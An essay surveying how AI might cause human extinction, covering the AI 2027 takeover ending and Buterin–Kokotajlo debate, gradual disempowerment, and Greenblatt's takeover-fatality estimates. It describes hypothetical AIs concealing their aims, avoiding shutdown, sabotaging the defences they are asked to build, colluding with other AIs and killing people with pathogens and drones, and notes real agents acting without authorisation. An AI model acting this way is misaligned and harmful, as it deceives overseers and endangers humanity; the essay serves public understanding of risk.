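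Replying to readers of another copy of *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the physicist wrote that he had only investigated one method Yudkowsky had proposed and had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole. One critic there thought the evidence was beside the point, which may be right if an AI could use something else. But the feasibility of nanobots matters if supporters use them to show that everyone could die at once. If nanobots aren't feasible, those supporters need another example of a weapon that could kill everyone at once.

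Nanotechnology is harder to assess than the other three threats because there is nothing comparable to measure. For those, the RAND team could start from the number of existing warheads, the effects of past plagues and the properties of known gases. Nobody has built a self-copying diamond machine, so nobody knows how fast it would multiply or what would stop it. Objections to one design don't rule out others, and even if physics allows such machines, that doesn't show when anyone could make them. The probabilities people give for this route mostly reflect their views on how much intelligence can achieve without trial and error.

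### The ending of *AI 2027*

The takeover branch of *AI 2027* ends with weapons closer to existing technology. By mid-2030, an AI called Consensus-1 has filled prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and the remaining people have become an obstacle. The AI spreads pathogens that infect almost everyone without causing alarm and then kill most of them within hours. Drones hunt down the few survivors, such as sailors on submarines and people in bunkers.

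The drones make up for the weakness that the RAND team found in a purely biological attack. In the terms that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use for the last stage of extinction, a vector kills most people and an agent pursues the rest. By then, Consensus-1 also has all four of RAND's capabilities: a robot economy that runs without people, physical control over factories and drones, the trust of governments, and extinction as an objective. It has that objective only because people are in the way.

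The deaths take very little time, but the story describes December 2027, about two and a half years before the attack, as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. At that stage, the AI avoids an open coup because people could still shut it down, and it gains influence by giving excellent advice and trading favours. The Existential Risk Observatory expects the same sequence, in which AI takes control before it kills people.

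In *My response to AI 2027*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts most of the story for the sake of argument but disputes the ending. He points out that the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029 and lists nanobots as an emerging technology by 2030, yet the defences of everyone except the leading AI barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put filters and sensors in buildings.

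He proposes several layers of protection. Better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light would reduce airborne transmission. Automatic tests would tell people within hours that they were infected, and environmental monitoring would pick up unfamiliar genetic sequences. Doctors could also strengthen people's immune systems in more general ways than today's vaccines do. Buterin offers rough figures of a fourfold reduction in transmission from cleaner air, a threefold reduction from immediate quarantine and a factor of 1.5 from better immunity. Multiplied together, they come to

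4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A disease's basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if the number falls below 1. Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, with common estimates of its R₀ running from 12 to 18. An eighteenfold reduction would bring that to between 0.67 and 1, about enough to stop measles from spreading. But Buterin's overall range is a reduction of 10 to 20 times, and measles would still spread after a tenfold reduction, with a value between 1.2 and 1.8.

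The pathogens in *AI 2027* also spread silently, which makes the quarantine factor the most doubtful. People can't use a test to decide when to isolate if it doesn't recognise the infection. Without that factor, the reduction is only sixfold, and a disease with an R₀ of 12 would still infect two people per case. Buterin's defence therefore relies heavily on the monitoring detecting a pathogen nobody has seen before.

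Even a value below 1 doesn't protect people from a determined attacker. At 0.8, each introduced case leads to five cases in total, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + ... = 5. That would end a natural outbreak, but an attacker who could start new outbreaks everywhere wouldn't need the disease to spread by itself.

Buterin admits that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. His arguments don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary ones), though he doubts that these could produce such a quick and complete victory. He also thinks incomplete protection could be enough, because a high probability of an attack failing even in part might deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

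Deterrence works better when an AI expects to keep more by not attacking. Suppose that an AI controls 90 per cent of the world's resources, that a successful attack would give it the other 10 per cent, and that it would lose everything if the attack failed. Attacking makes sense only if the probability of success is above 90 per cent. If the AI also expects a 50 per cent chance that people will shut it down if it leaves them alone, peace is worth half as much to it, and an attack makes sense at any probability above 45 per cent. Good air filters would therefore be much more likely to deter the first AI than the second.

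Buterin says the defences have three preconditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must be in charge of physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them. And it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody tries to prepare. Buterin is more optimistic than most experts about the second condition. He expects defenders to have the advantage eventually, because software developers could use equally capable AI to find mistakes in their programs before releasing them. For the third, he wants people to have AI assistants that are loyal to them and can analyse attempts at persuasion. He thinks it might be enough if politicians, officials and a few others had them.

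Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, concedes that real events would be less "clean" than the ending, which he and his co-authors had kept simple and short, and he can imagine a messy war instead. He also agrees that a friendly AI of similar strength could prepare defences against any particular attack, but he expects power to be too concentrated by then for this to happen. In the takeover branch, the leading company believes it has made its AI safe and the government trusts it. If the most capable systems are all misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend, the same systems would be responsible for building the defences. They could build them badly or leave out the ones that would work against them.

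Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, doubts that an AI could do this unnoticed. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a very good idea that the AI had left out, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo answers that people would disagree about whether the omission was sinister. Companies today neglect measures that outsiders consider important, and this rarely convinces everyone of bad intent. Davidson's test could still be useful evidence, but someone in authority would have to be willing to act on it.

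They also disagree about how large a lead an AI would need. Kokotajlo fears defenders who were six months behind would lose. Davidson thinks six months matters less when it takes years to build things in the physical world. Kokotajlo would feel better if several companies were within three months of the leader, provided at least one had a trustworthy AI. He doubts this will happen, because the extra work needed to make an AI trustworthy could take more than three months. Lukas Finnveden, a third participant, adds that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

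Competition between AIs therefore helps only if one of them is on humanity's side. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a world closer to the one Buterin has in mind, in which two rivals enter 2027 only a month behind the leading company. The team made this change from *AI 2027* because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, which made a single dominant company look less certain.

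Both men think that slower AI development would give defenders more time. Buterin also concludes that helping one well-meaning company win the race is dangerous, since nobody could resist its AI if it turned out to be misaligned. Kokotajlo partly agrees, and favours international coordination over a single dominant company. But he maintains that the most powerful AIs must be trustworthy. He notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armour.

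### What current systems can do

Current AI falls well short of these scenarios. According to Axios, the International AI Safety Report for 2026 concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control of them. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But AI agents took harmful actions without authorisation in 2026, which is evidence that developers can't always keep them within set limits.

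Those incidents are relevant to only some of RAND's four capabilities. Breaking into a computer system shows that an agent can get past certain safeguards, but not that it could conceal a long campaign, operate a factory or keep running without human maintenance. An agent can also break rules in pursuit of an ordinary task without having a goal of harming anyone.

According to The Sociable, the RAND team's pathogen scenario requires an AI to acquire, design and deploy a pathogen, and then to reach the people who had isolated themselves. An AI system that helps a beginner complete laboratory work makes one of the early steps easier. That help could substantially raise the risk of a deadly epidemic but hardly change the chance that someone reaches the last survivors.

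The early steps may also be the ones that people can carry out without a superintelligence. The RAND report says, in a passage quoted by the Existential Risk Observatory, that various human actors could plausibly carry out an attack with a novel pathogen in the future. Axios mentions a separate RAND report with nine ways to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons, including stricter controls and safeguards. Such measures would be worthwhile even if no epidemic could kill everyone, because one that killed 1 per cent of humanity would cause 80 million deaths.

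## Slow routes: loss of influence, subsistence and births

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could permanently lose its influence through many sensible-looking decisions to let AI do what people do now. This could happen without weapons, enemies, power-seeking AI or a sudden large jump in any system's capabilities. They think the process could plausibly end in extinction, because people need substantial resources to live and might lose the means to obtain them. But most of their argument concerns the loss of influence, and they say much less about how everyone would then die.

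### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

Large social systems serve people fairly well, but this isn't guaranteed. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also rely on people to keep them running, and Kulveit and colleagues think this reliance may matter more than deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has relied on people.

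In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and workers have received about 60 per cent of output for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and most buyers can afford it because someone pays them for their own work. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, workers moved to other jobs. If AI does nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, workers may have few other jobs to move to.

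Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because a firm that keeps people in charge would lose business to faster rivals. Employers pay taxes and social contributions on human workers, who take years to train, but can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Fewer people train for a job they expect machines to take, which gives employers another reason to automate it.

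Governments also depend on people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States funded schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies would be in a similar position, and if machines policed its streets, it wouldn't need obedient soldiers either.

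Culture depends on people to carry its ideas, so an ideology that destroyed the communities that held it usually died out with them, which limited its harm. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology alive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues offer "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early and fairly harmless example. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies will now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney became famous because people found it entertaining, so it is weak evidence that ideas can spread without people.

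The three systems may not correct one another. If wages disappear, for instance, a government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but this would move the problem from the economy to politics, because people would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their growing profits on influencing laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

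*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's notes on the paper with replies from some of its authors, raises a good question. If the three systems reinforce one another and all start out serving people fairly well, why wouldn't they help one another continue to do so? The links between them could spread improvement as well as decline. The argument therefore depends on whether competition pushes all three the same way, and how strongly.

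Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs despite a booming economy. An explanation of extinction has to show how the first leads to the second, or how people could die out while still comfortable.

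### Measurable goals, competition and fragility

Christiano's "whimper" scenario in *What failure looks like* also ends with people unable to influence the course of society, but it adds an explanation of why they might not agree that anything is wrong. As AI systems get better at meeting measurable goals, human reasoning gradually becomes less able to compete with manipulation refined by trial and error. He expects legitimate arguments about whether the systems' purposes are really worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

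Christiano did not expect this process to kill people by itself. In the discussion below *What failure looks like*, he wrote that developers could probably train AI systems not to kill anyone, because people would reject such behaviour whenever they saw it. He expected a violent takeover by systems with goals of their own to follow soon, possibly within about a year. He described the whimper because he thought it covered the last period in which people could still have changed the outcome, though someone looking back might hardly notice that period.

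Critch (2021) makes competition the main cause in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His central story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. Firms that use it heavily overtake those that don't, until automated companies in mining, construction and utilities trade mainly with one another. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone agrees the companies are dangerous, people depend on them too much to shut them down.

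Critch then changes the details of the story but keeps the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate and regulators demand better reports. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one person wanders off, no matter who is in front. If competition works like this, shutting down one dangerous company would achieve little because another would take its place. Governments would have to reduce the competitive pressure on all companies.

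This is a valuable point about prevention, but several versions of the story, all by Critch, don't show that the ending is likely. A fully automated firm could trade with the others and still serve its shareholders, who need clean water like everyone else. The story therefore depends on the companies' goals diverging from their owners' interests, so Critch gives the companies opaque objectives that developers shaped in the early years to make the businesses productive.

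*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a scenario by Kasirzadeh that combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. People usually treat these harms as ethical or social problems rather than threats to humanity's existence. In her account, they can together weaken society and contribute to its collapse, even if AI never takes over the economy.

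### Land, water and food

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says humans would be unlikely to survive for long once AIs controlled the future and a growing share of its resources. Kulveit and colleagues compare disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend for food and shelter on a system they neither understand nor influence. Powerlessness alone doesn't explain why people would die out, since farmers feed powerless cattle in order to sell them. But AIs running the economy would have no such reason to feed people.

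Critch and Tsimerman describe how people could starve without anyone intending it. In their story, robots win legal rights because their owners think of them as friends and because many robots argue that they are sentient. Voters like AI politicians, who debate well and avoid scandals. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons, promise their earnings to charity, and soon become the main producers and consumers. People also become a minority of the electorate.

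Landowners then find that solar panels and other machine infrastructure earn more than crops. Food supplies shrink, and in some regions pollution that doesn't harm machines becomes toxic to people. Protesters have neither money nor votes to bargain with, and machines deliberately kill those who turn violent. Most of the remaining people die within a few years of the world giving up agriculture, although nobody intends the famine.

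Whether economic growth leads to hunger depends on how the price of food changes relative to people's incomes. Suppose a family spends 10 per cent of its income on food. Its income grows by 5 per cent a year, but food prices rise by 10 per cent a year because machines compete for the land. Food would take up the whole income after t years, where

0.10 × (1.10 / 1.05)^t = 1.

The answer is about 50 years, by which time the family's income would be eleven times its starting level. If food prices rose by only 4 per cent a year, food would become easier to afford every year, however small humanity's share of the economy became. A falling share is therefore dangerous only if the things people need become scarce enough.

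Kulveit and colleagues report that the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) suggest rapidly multiplying AI systems could make basic necessities unaffordable, while people might be too weak to defend their property rights. Markets could also stop supplying goods for humans. If people make up a tiny share of customers, companies may no longer find it worth maintaining the factories and transport that food production needs.

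High prices alone would not cause extinction, because families who grow their own food on their own land don't have to outbid anyone. An explanation of extinction also needs a reason these families would lose their land or be unable to grow food on it. They could lose the land through confiscation or a land tax they can't pay, or widespread pollution could stop crops from growing. Critch and Tsimerman do not specify how this would happen.

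The companies in Critch's scenario go further and deplete farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. Losing the oxygen would kill even the most isolated community, but oxygen is by far the hardest of the three to use up because the atmosphere holds so much. Losing farmland is much easier to imagine, but fishing communities and people with stored food would survive for longer. The machine economy would have to expand almost everywhere, or change the whole environment, to leave no survivors.

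### Dependence and a later shock

People could also live well for centuries and then die because they had forgotten how to live without machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills that AI is about to take over. If people everywhere stopped learning farming, medicine and repair work, a war or solar storm that disabled the machines could be fatal.

The risk depends heavily on how long the dependence lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a shock happens once every 200 years on average. It never kills everyone while people can feed themselves, but it does so 5 per cent of the time when they can't. For a dependent population, the annual probability of extinction is then 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025, and the probability over T years is

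1 − (1 − 0.00025)^T.

This comes to about 1.2 per cent over 50 years and 22 per cent over 1,000 years. A temporary loss of skills during a difficult transition would therefore be much less dangerous than a permanent one.

The calculation assumes that everyone is dependent. A few thousand people who kept farming by hand, for religious reasons or as a hobby, could survive a shock that killed everyone else. Governments could support such communities at little cost. This route leads to extinction only if these communities disappear first or the shock reaches them too, as a change in the atmosphere might.

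### Births below replacement

Humanity could also disappear without anyone dying early. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI companions that offer more patience and affection than people can easily get from one another. Governments that no longer needed workers or soldiers would have less reason to support parents. Either development could lower birth rates.

A population replaces itself when women have about 2.1 children on average. The figure is slightly above two because more boys than girls are born and some children die before they can become parents. If women have F children on average and a generation lasts 30 years, a population that starts at N₀ will, after t years, number

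N(t) = N₀ × (F / 2.1)^(t/30).

With one child per woman, each generation is 48 per cent as large as the one before. A population of 8.2 billion falls to about 4.9 million in 300 years, and to 1,000 in about 640 years. Small changes in the birth rate would change these figures greatly.

| Children per woman | People left after 300 years | Years until 1,000 people are left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 280 million | 1,420 |
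| 1.0 | 4.9 million | 640 |
| 0.5 | 4,800 | 330 |

The formula assumes that the whole world has the same birth rate from the first day and for centuries afterwards. It also leaves out age structure. A young population can keep growing for decades after its birth rate falls, because many people have yet to reach childbearing age. This would delay the decline but not stop it. Longer lives would slow it, and if medicine ended ageing, as in *AI 2027*, low birth rates alone would hardly reduce the population.

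The assumption that everyone behaves alike is the hardest to defend. If 0.1 per cent of today's population, or 8.2 million people, belonged to groups that averaged three children per woman, and all their descendants did the same, the world's population would fall to a low of about 145 million after roughly 210 years and then grow. After 300 years, these groups would number about 290 million and everyone else 4.9 million. Even without distinct groups, selection would push birth rates up if people from large families tended to have large families themselves, whether because of genes or upbringing.

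A group with high fertility can still shrink if too many of its children leave. A group that averages three children needs to keep at least 70 per cent of them in its way of life to reach the replacement rate of about 2.1 (0.7 × 3). If it keeps only 60 per cent, the effective figure is 1.8 and the group shrinks too. AI companions and entertainment could draw young people away from such groups, and this is where a change in culture would matter most. But for falling births to cause extinction, this would have to happen to every group with high fertility, including any that avoided the technology.

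Governments would also have centuries to respond with money, childcare or fertility treatment, so a purely voluntary decline to zero seems unlikely. Extinction through falling births is easier to explain if an AI in control of the world prevents births, or if low birth rates first reduce humanity to a few million dependent people and a shock then kills them.

### Property, taxes and votes

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages could disappear but points out that people would still own the machines, and AI advisers could invest their money for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could copy them so quickly that competition would push those wages down towards running costs, leaving the systems little to save. Voters could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent. On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality between people, but not the disempowerment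 of everyone.

This objection is especially strong against predictions of extinction. If 10,000 owners kept enough wealth and land to feed themselves, humanity would survive even if everyone else starved. One participant in the discussion notes that a government or a few very rich people could keep all of humanity alive with a small part of their wealth, at least while populations grew slowly.

One of the paper's authors replied that property and taxes work only as long as a state enforces them, so the argument implies that everyone would depend more on the state. Another participant added that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. Formal ownership can also outlast control. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though the king now has little say in how the government spends it.

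Other participants objected that kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded after conflicts with their parliaments, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they feared the same fate. On that reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent takeover that frightens other rulers into surrendering.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a related example from a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocrats had most of the advantages at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Investors who hold the wrong assets during an AI boom could lose out in the same way. But the aristocrats did not starve when they lost influence, and the British royal family still has its castles. Both examples support relative disempowerment much better than a loss of subsistence.

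Owners might also choose to end humanity. Some people already believe that AI should replace humans, a view known as successionism. In the discussion, one participant imagines governments requiring everyone to move into a computer simulation to save money and prevent suffering. If nobody kept a biological body, this would count as extinction under the strict definition, even if the people in the simulation considered themselves alive.

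### Advice from aligned AI

The critic argues that leaders with aligned and truthful AI would know when they were about to lose control. Only a few states and companies lead the field, so they should be able to agree on a response, and AI could help them negotiate. The critic therefore sees no reason why these leaders would let competition destroy them.

AI might not stay half-aligned for long. In the discussion of *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage. If they couldn't, they would soon lose control almost completely. He allowed for one exception, in which AI takes over some countries while people keep control of others. The critic makes a similar argument, with millions of AIs researching alignment at more than 100 times human speed. If either is right, the slow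 route is unstable and would usually end in recovery or a takeover.

Christiano was less sure. He thought people would most likely solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected that they would still have prevented the obvious disasters but not the subtle ones, so there might be a period of gradual decline.

People who replied to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asked whose wishes a government's AI would follow. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving its decisions without understanding them. If it served the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. One of them pointed out that leaders regularly appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones, so better advice may not be enough.

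Some leaders could knowingly make a bad bargain. Another author imagines someone who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI act without constraint afterwards. Each person who accepts such a deal gains an advantage over those who refuse, so others feel pressure to accept one too. Companies might likewise choose a less trustworthy AI over a safer one because it performed better.

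To test the objection, the critic tried to make the strongest case for the opposite view. In the resulting scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs. To stay competitive, people must use AI systems that divert over 99 per cent of the value they create to their own worthless projects. People adopt beliefs that justify this, and companies stop selling AI that tells unpleasant truths. The critic found the scenario coherent and more convincing than expected, but still improbable. The version in which everyone dies was the hardest to believe, because people would see the danger coming and have strong reasons to cooperate.

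### Resistance

Jedlička's main complaint about gradual scenarios is that in them society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. According to Jedlička, both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as people organising, passing laws, boycotting products and sometimes revolting. Their reactions depend on what they believe about AI as well as what it does. A rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money, and fear of AI could similarly change its development before any of the feared losses occurred.

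The complaint is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider protest. They argue that AI could predict unrest and stop it early, and that automated police wouldn't refuse orders. In one version of Critch's story, governments leave the automated companies open because closing them would mean fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. But these obstacles appear late. In the early years, workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and the state still needs human police. Jedlička's objection is strongest for that period, and a slow route is convincing only if it includes a reason resistance would fail then.

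Resistance also doesn't guarantee a better outcome. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life caused by the expectation of very powerful AI. Such a break could stop a dangerous development or lead to a major conflict while the technology was still spreading. A slow route might then become a sudden one.

### Time to notice and correct

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. The process would unfold in public, so people could study it as it happened and use better AI to respond, whereas a takeover or coup may be too advanced to stop by the time anyone notices it.

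A slow route to extinction may become irreversible long before it becomes deadly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2002, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, that a "whimper" might take a long time to play out even though near-term choices had already made it inevitable. For example, a government that has handed control of its army to AI can't count on the army to help it reverse that decision.

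The process may also be fast by historical standards. In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch placed most of the danger of losing control to an automated economy between 2030 and 2040, with the last human deaths between 2040 and 2050. On that timeline, people would have far less time to act than in the birth-rate calculation, where humanity still numbers in the millions after 300 years. If people lost their farmland, they would have only until food stocks ran out, plus whatever warning they had before the crops disappeared.

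People would also need to measure how much influence they were losing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much popular content people create themselves and how common close relationships with AI are. For politics, they would use the complexity of laws as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand them. They don't calculate any of these measures, and they leave open how to tell whether AI is helping people make decisions or replacing them.

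Some familiar statistics could hide a loss of influence. A household may have a good income but no say over the system that provides it, and a politician may sign every law while AI systems write them. Kulveit and colleagues also present a simple model, based on work by Korinek and Suh, in which AI gradually takes over all tasks. Wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the remaining tasks, and then collapse before automation is complete. A government that waited for wages to fall before acting would therefore lose much of the time it had to act.

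## Whether loss of control would end in extinction

Many sudden and slow routes pass through a stage in which AI systems hold power and people are still alive. Someone working back from extinction has to explain why those people then died. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that there is about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction if misaligned AI systems take over. Averaging over all the outcomes of such a takeover, he expects about half of the people now alive to die.

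Greenblatt describes his notes as "pretty low-effort" and the topic as very speculative. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so his percentages and those of his critics are personal judgements. But he breaks his estimate into parts, so readers can see which assumptions matter most.

Greenblatt's definitions affect the result. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. If an AI let the population shrink by 5 per cent a year, about 1,700 people would still be alive after 300 years, so he would not count this as extinction even if the last of them died later. His definition of death is broader than usual. It includes changing people without their consent in ways they would consider as bad as dying, or so much that they become extremely different people. It also includes uploading (scanning a brain and running it as software), unless the person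 agrees or would accept it on reflection. If an AI rewired everyone's brain so that they approved of it, Greenblatt would call that extinction, though *Homo sapiens* would survive biologically.

### Three causes of death

An AI might kill people to win power or to secure its hold on it. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise. Failed attempts by other AIs could add to the deaths. But killing fewer people could help an AI, for example by keeping its human allies loyal. Greenblatt guesses that the struggle for power would kill about 25 per cent of people on average but has only a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction. The gap is plausible because an AI can break organised resistance without finding everyone on remote islands. The Existential Risk Observatory also points out that an AI in control would have no need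 to hurry.

Human coups usually kill a small share of the population, and Greenblatt takes this as some evidence that an AI takeover could also kill a small share. His critics answer that coup leaders want subjects to rule, or at least foreign buyers for the country's minerals, while an AI with enough robots needs neither. Greenblatt replies that mass killing can also be a bad strategy. In *AI 2027*, killing people early would have risked a strong response, and the AI had little need to kill them by the time it did.

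People could also die as a by-product of industrial expansion. AIs might build so much machinery that its heat boils the oceans, or take the living world apart for energy and materials. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone if the AIs held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive. They could avoid this by slowing down for long enough to build shelters and move people into them, which he thinks would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year. An AI that expects to spread to other galaxies would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use by waiting that long. People might then survive in shelters on a ruined planet, though he thinks even preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of those resources.

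Finally, an AI might want to kill people or do something to them that amounts to killing. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so a misaligned AI might develop strong preferences about what people should be like. An AI might also harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them. Greenblatt considers such motives unlikely, giving them an 8 per cent chance of causing many deaths, including a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

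A slight concern for humans could prevent the deaths from industrial expansion but would do little about the other two causes. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive would build the shelters. But if sparing people lowered its chance of gaining those resources by one percentage point, its expected loss would be ten million times what it is willing to give up. A slight concern would not outweigh a strong wish to kill or alter people either.

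Even for industrial expansion, a slight concern for humans might not be enough. An impatient AI could regard a month's delay as a serious loss. Several AIs might be competing so fiercely that none could slow down without falling behind. Or an AI might never act on such a small priority, much as people and organisations neglect things they would like to do, even when those things would take little effort.

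### How the numbers fit together

Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that this would not be enough at 20 per cent. The chance that a motive exists and is sufficient is therefore

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or about 70 per cent. He also sees a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, which lowers his 20 per cent to about 15 and raises the result to 0.72. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all, which makes survival a little more likely again. This leaves a probability of about 25 per cent that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including 15 per cent for extinction.

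| Cause | Probability of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die, and smaller losses in other cases |
| Active motives to kill | 4% | A further 4% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, including the cases of extinction |

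The three probabilities of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. Strictly, the 5 per cent applies only to the 85 per cent of cases in which expansion has not already killed everyone, so the total is nearer 23, but the inputs are too rough for this to matter. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The expected share of deaths is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

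Greenblatt does not show how he gets the 35 per cent, but his other figures produce roughly the same number. They imply that, if humanity survives, industrial expansion kills about 16 per cent of people on average, the takeover about 21 per cent and active motives about 4 per cent. If the three act independently, the share who die is 1 − 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.96, or about 36 per cent.

His average of one half reflects a sizeable probability that everyone dies and another that most people live, not an expectation that half of humanity will survive. He also doubts that moderate changes to the estimate should affect what people do, because even the survivors of a takeover would have lost control of the future.

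### Whether an AI would have a reason to spare people

The estimate depends most on the 85 per cent chance that AIs would care even a little. One reader, commenting below Greenblatt's notes, put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Replacing 85 with 15 in the calculation lowers the chance that concern exists and is sufficient from 68 to 12 per cent. Greenblatt thinks fully powerful AIs without such concern would kill everyone, so this change alone would make extinction very likely, unless the AIs had no interest in rapid expansion.

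Greenblatt expects a motive to spare people to come from the AI's own preferences or from trade with others who care about people. The AI might meet aliens who would trade for living humans. He also considers acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each help the other because they predict the other will do the same. For example, an AI might spare people because it expects a distant civilisation to help beings the AI cares about in return. *why asi might preserve its progenitors* similarly argues that even a misaligned superintelligence could have selfish reasons to preserve humanity, if it gives some weight to the possibility of meeting aliens, their AIs or whoever might be simulating it.

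Such a trade could be worthwhile for an AI even if it was unlikely to find a buyer. Suppose keeping people alive takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and a buyer would give the equivalent of a thousandth of those resources for them. The AI would break even if it thought it had a one-in-a-million chance of finding such a buyer. But the buyer might be just as happy with stored brain scans, which the AI could keep after killing everyone. Under Greenblatt's definition, people whose scans are never run count as dead. The reader who gave 10 to 15 per cent thought aliens would also need a very specific kind of kindness, because they would have to mind the loss of humans even if a trillion happy beings existed elsewhere.

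In later discussion, Greenblatt put the chance of enough concern from the AI at about 35 per cent and the chance of enough incentive from trade at about 75 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84 per cent, close to his original figure. But he accepts that they are correlated, because both depend on how natural it is for intelligent beings to come to care about others. His 75 per cent figure is also conditional on the AI caring about such trades and on nobody offering more for a different outcome. The correlation and these conditions both reduce the total, and most of the optimism depends on a form of trade that nobody has observed.

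Yudkowsky and Soares are much less hopeful. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on their book's website, they note that people could easily keep 41 stones at home or feed the nearest anthill, but hardly anyone does. They argue that an AI would preserve humans only if it preferred that to any other use of the same resources. Keeping eight billion people alive at 100 watts each takes about 800 gigawatts, which they accept is tiny for a civilisation that can harvest a star's energy. But such a civilisation might surround the Sun with solar collectors. To keep humans alive, it would then have to leave a moving gap for the Earth's sunlight and prevent the collectors' waste heat from overheating the planet.

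Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that AIs would preserve humans as people protect endangered species. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they call the human wish to preserve nature a contingent drive, and expect AIs to develop strange desires instead. Even if an AI did have preferences about humans, they doubt that the results would be good for people, because it might prefer an altered version of humanity that satisfied those preferences more fully.

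Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "slight concern". An AI with the first kind of concern sets aside a fixed share of its resources for people, however rich it becomes. An AI with the second kind compares human survival with whatever else the same resources could achieve. In an example of the second kind from the reader's comment on Greenblatt's notes, killing one person counts as a loss of 1 unit, and the AI can produce 1,000 units of value from each star. Killing eight billion people is therefore as large a loss to the AI as losing eight million stars.

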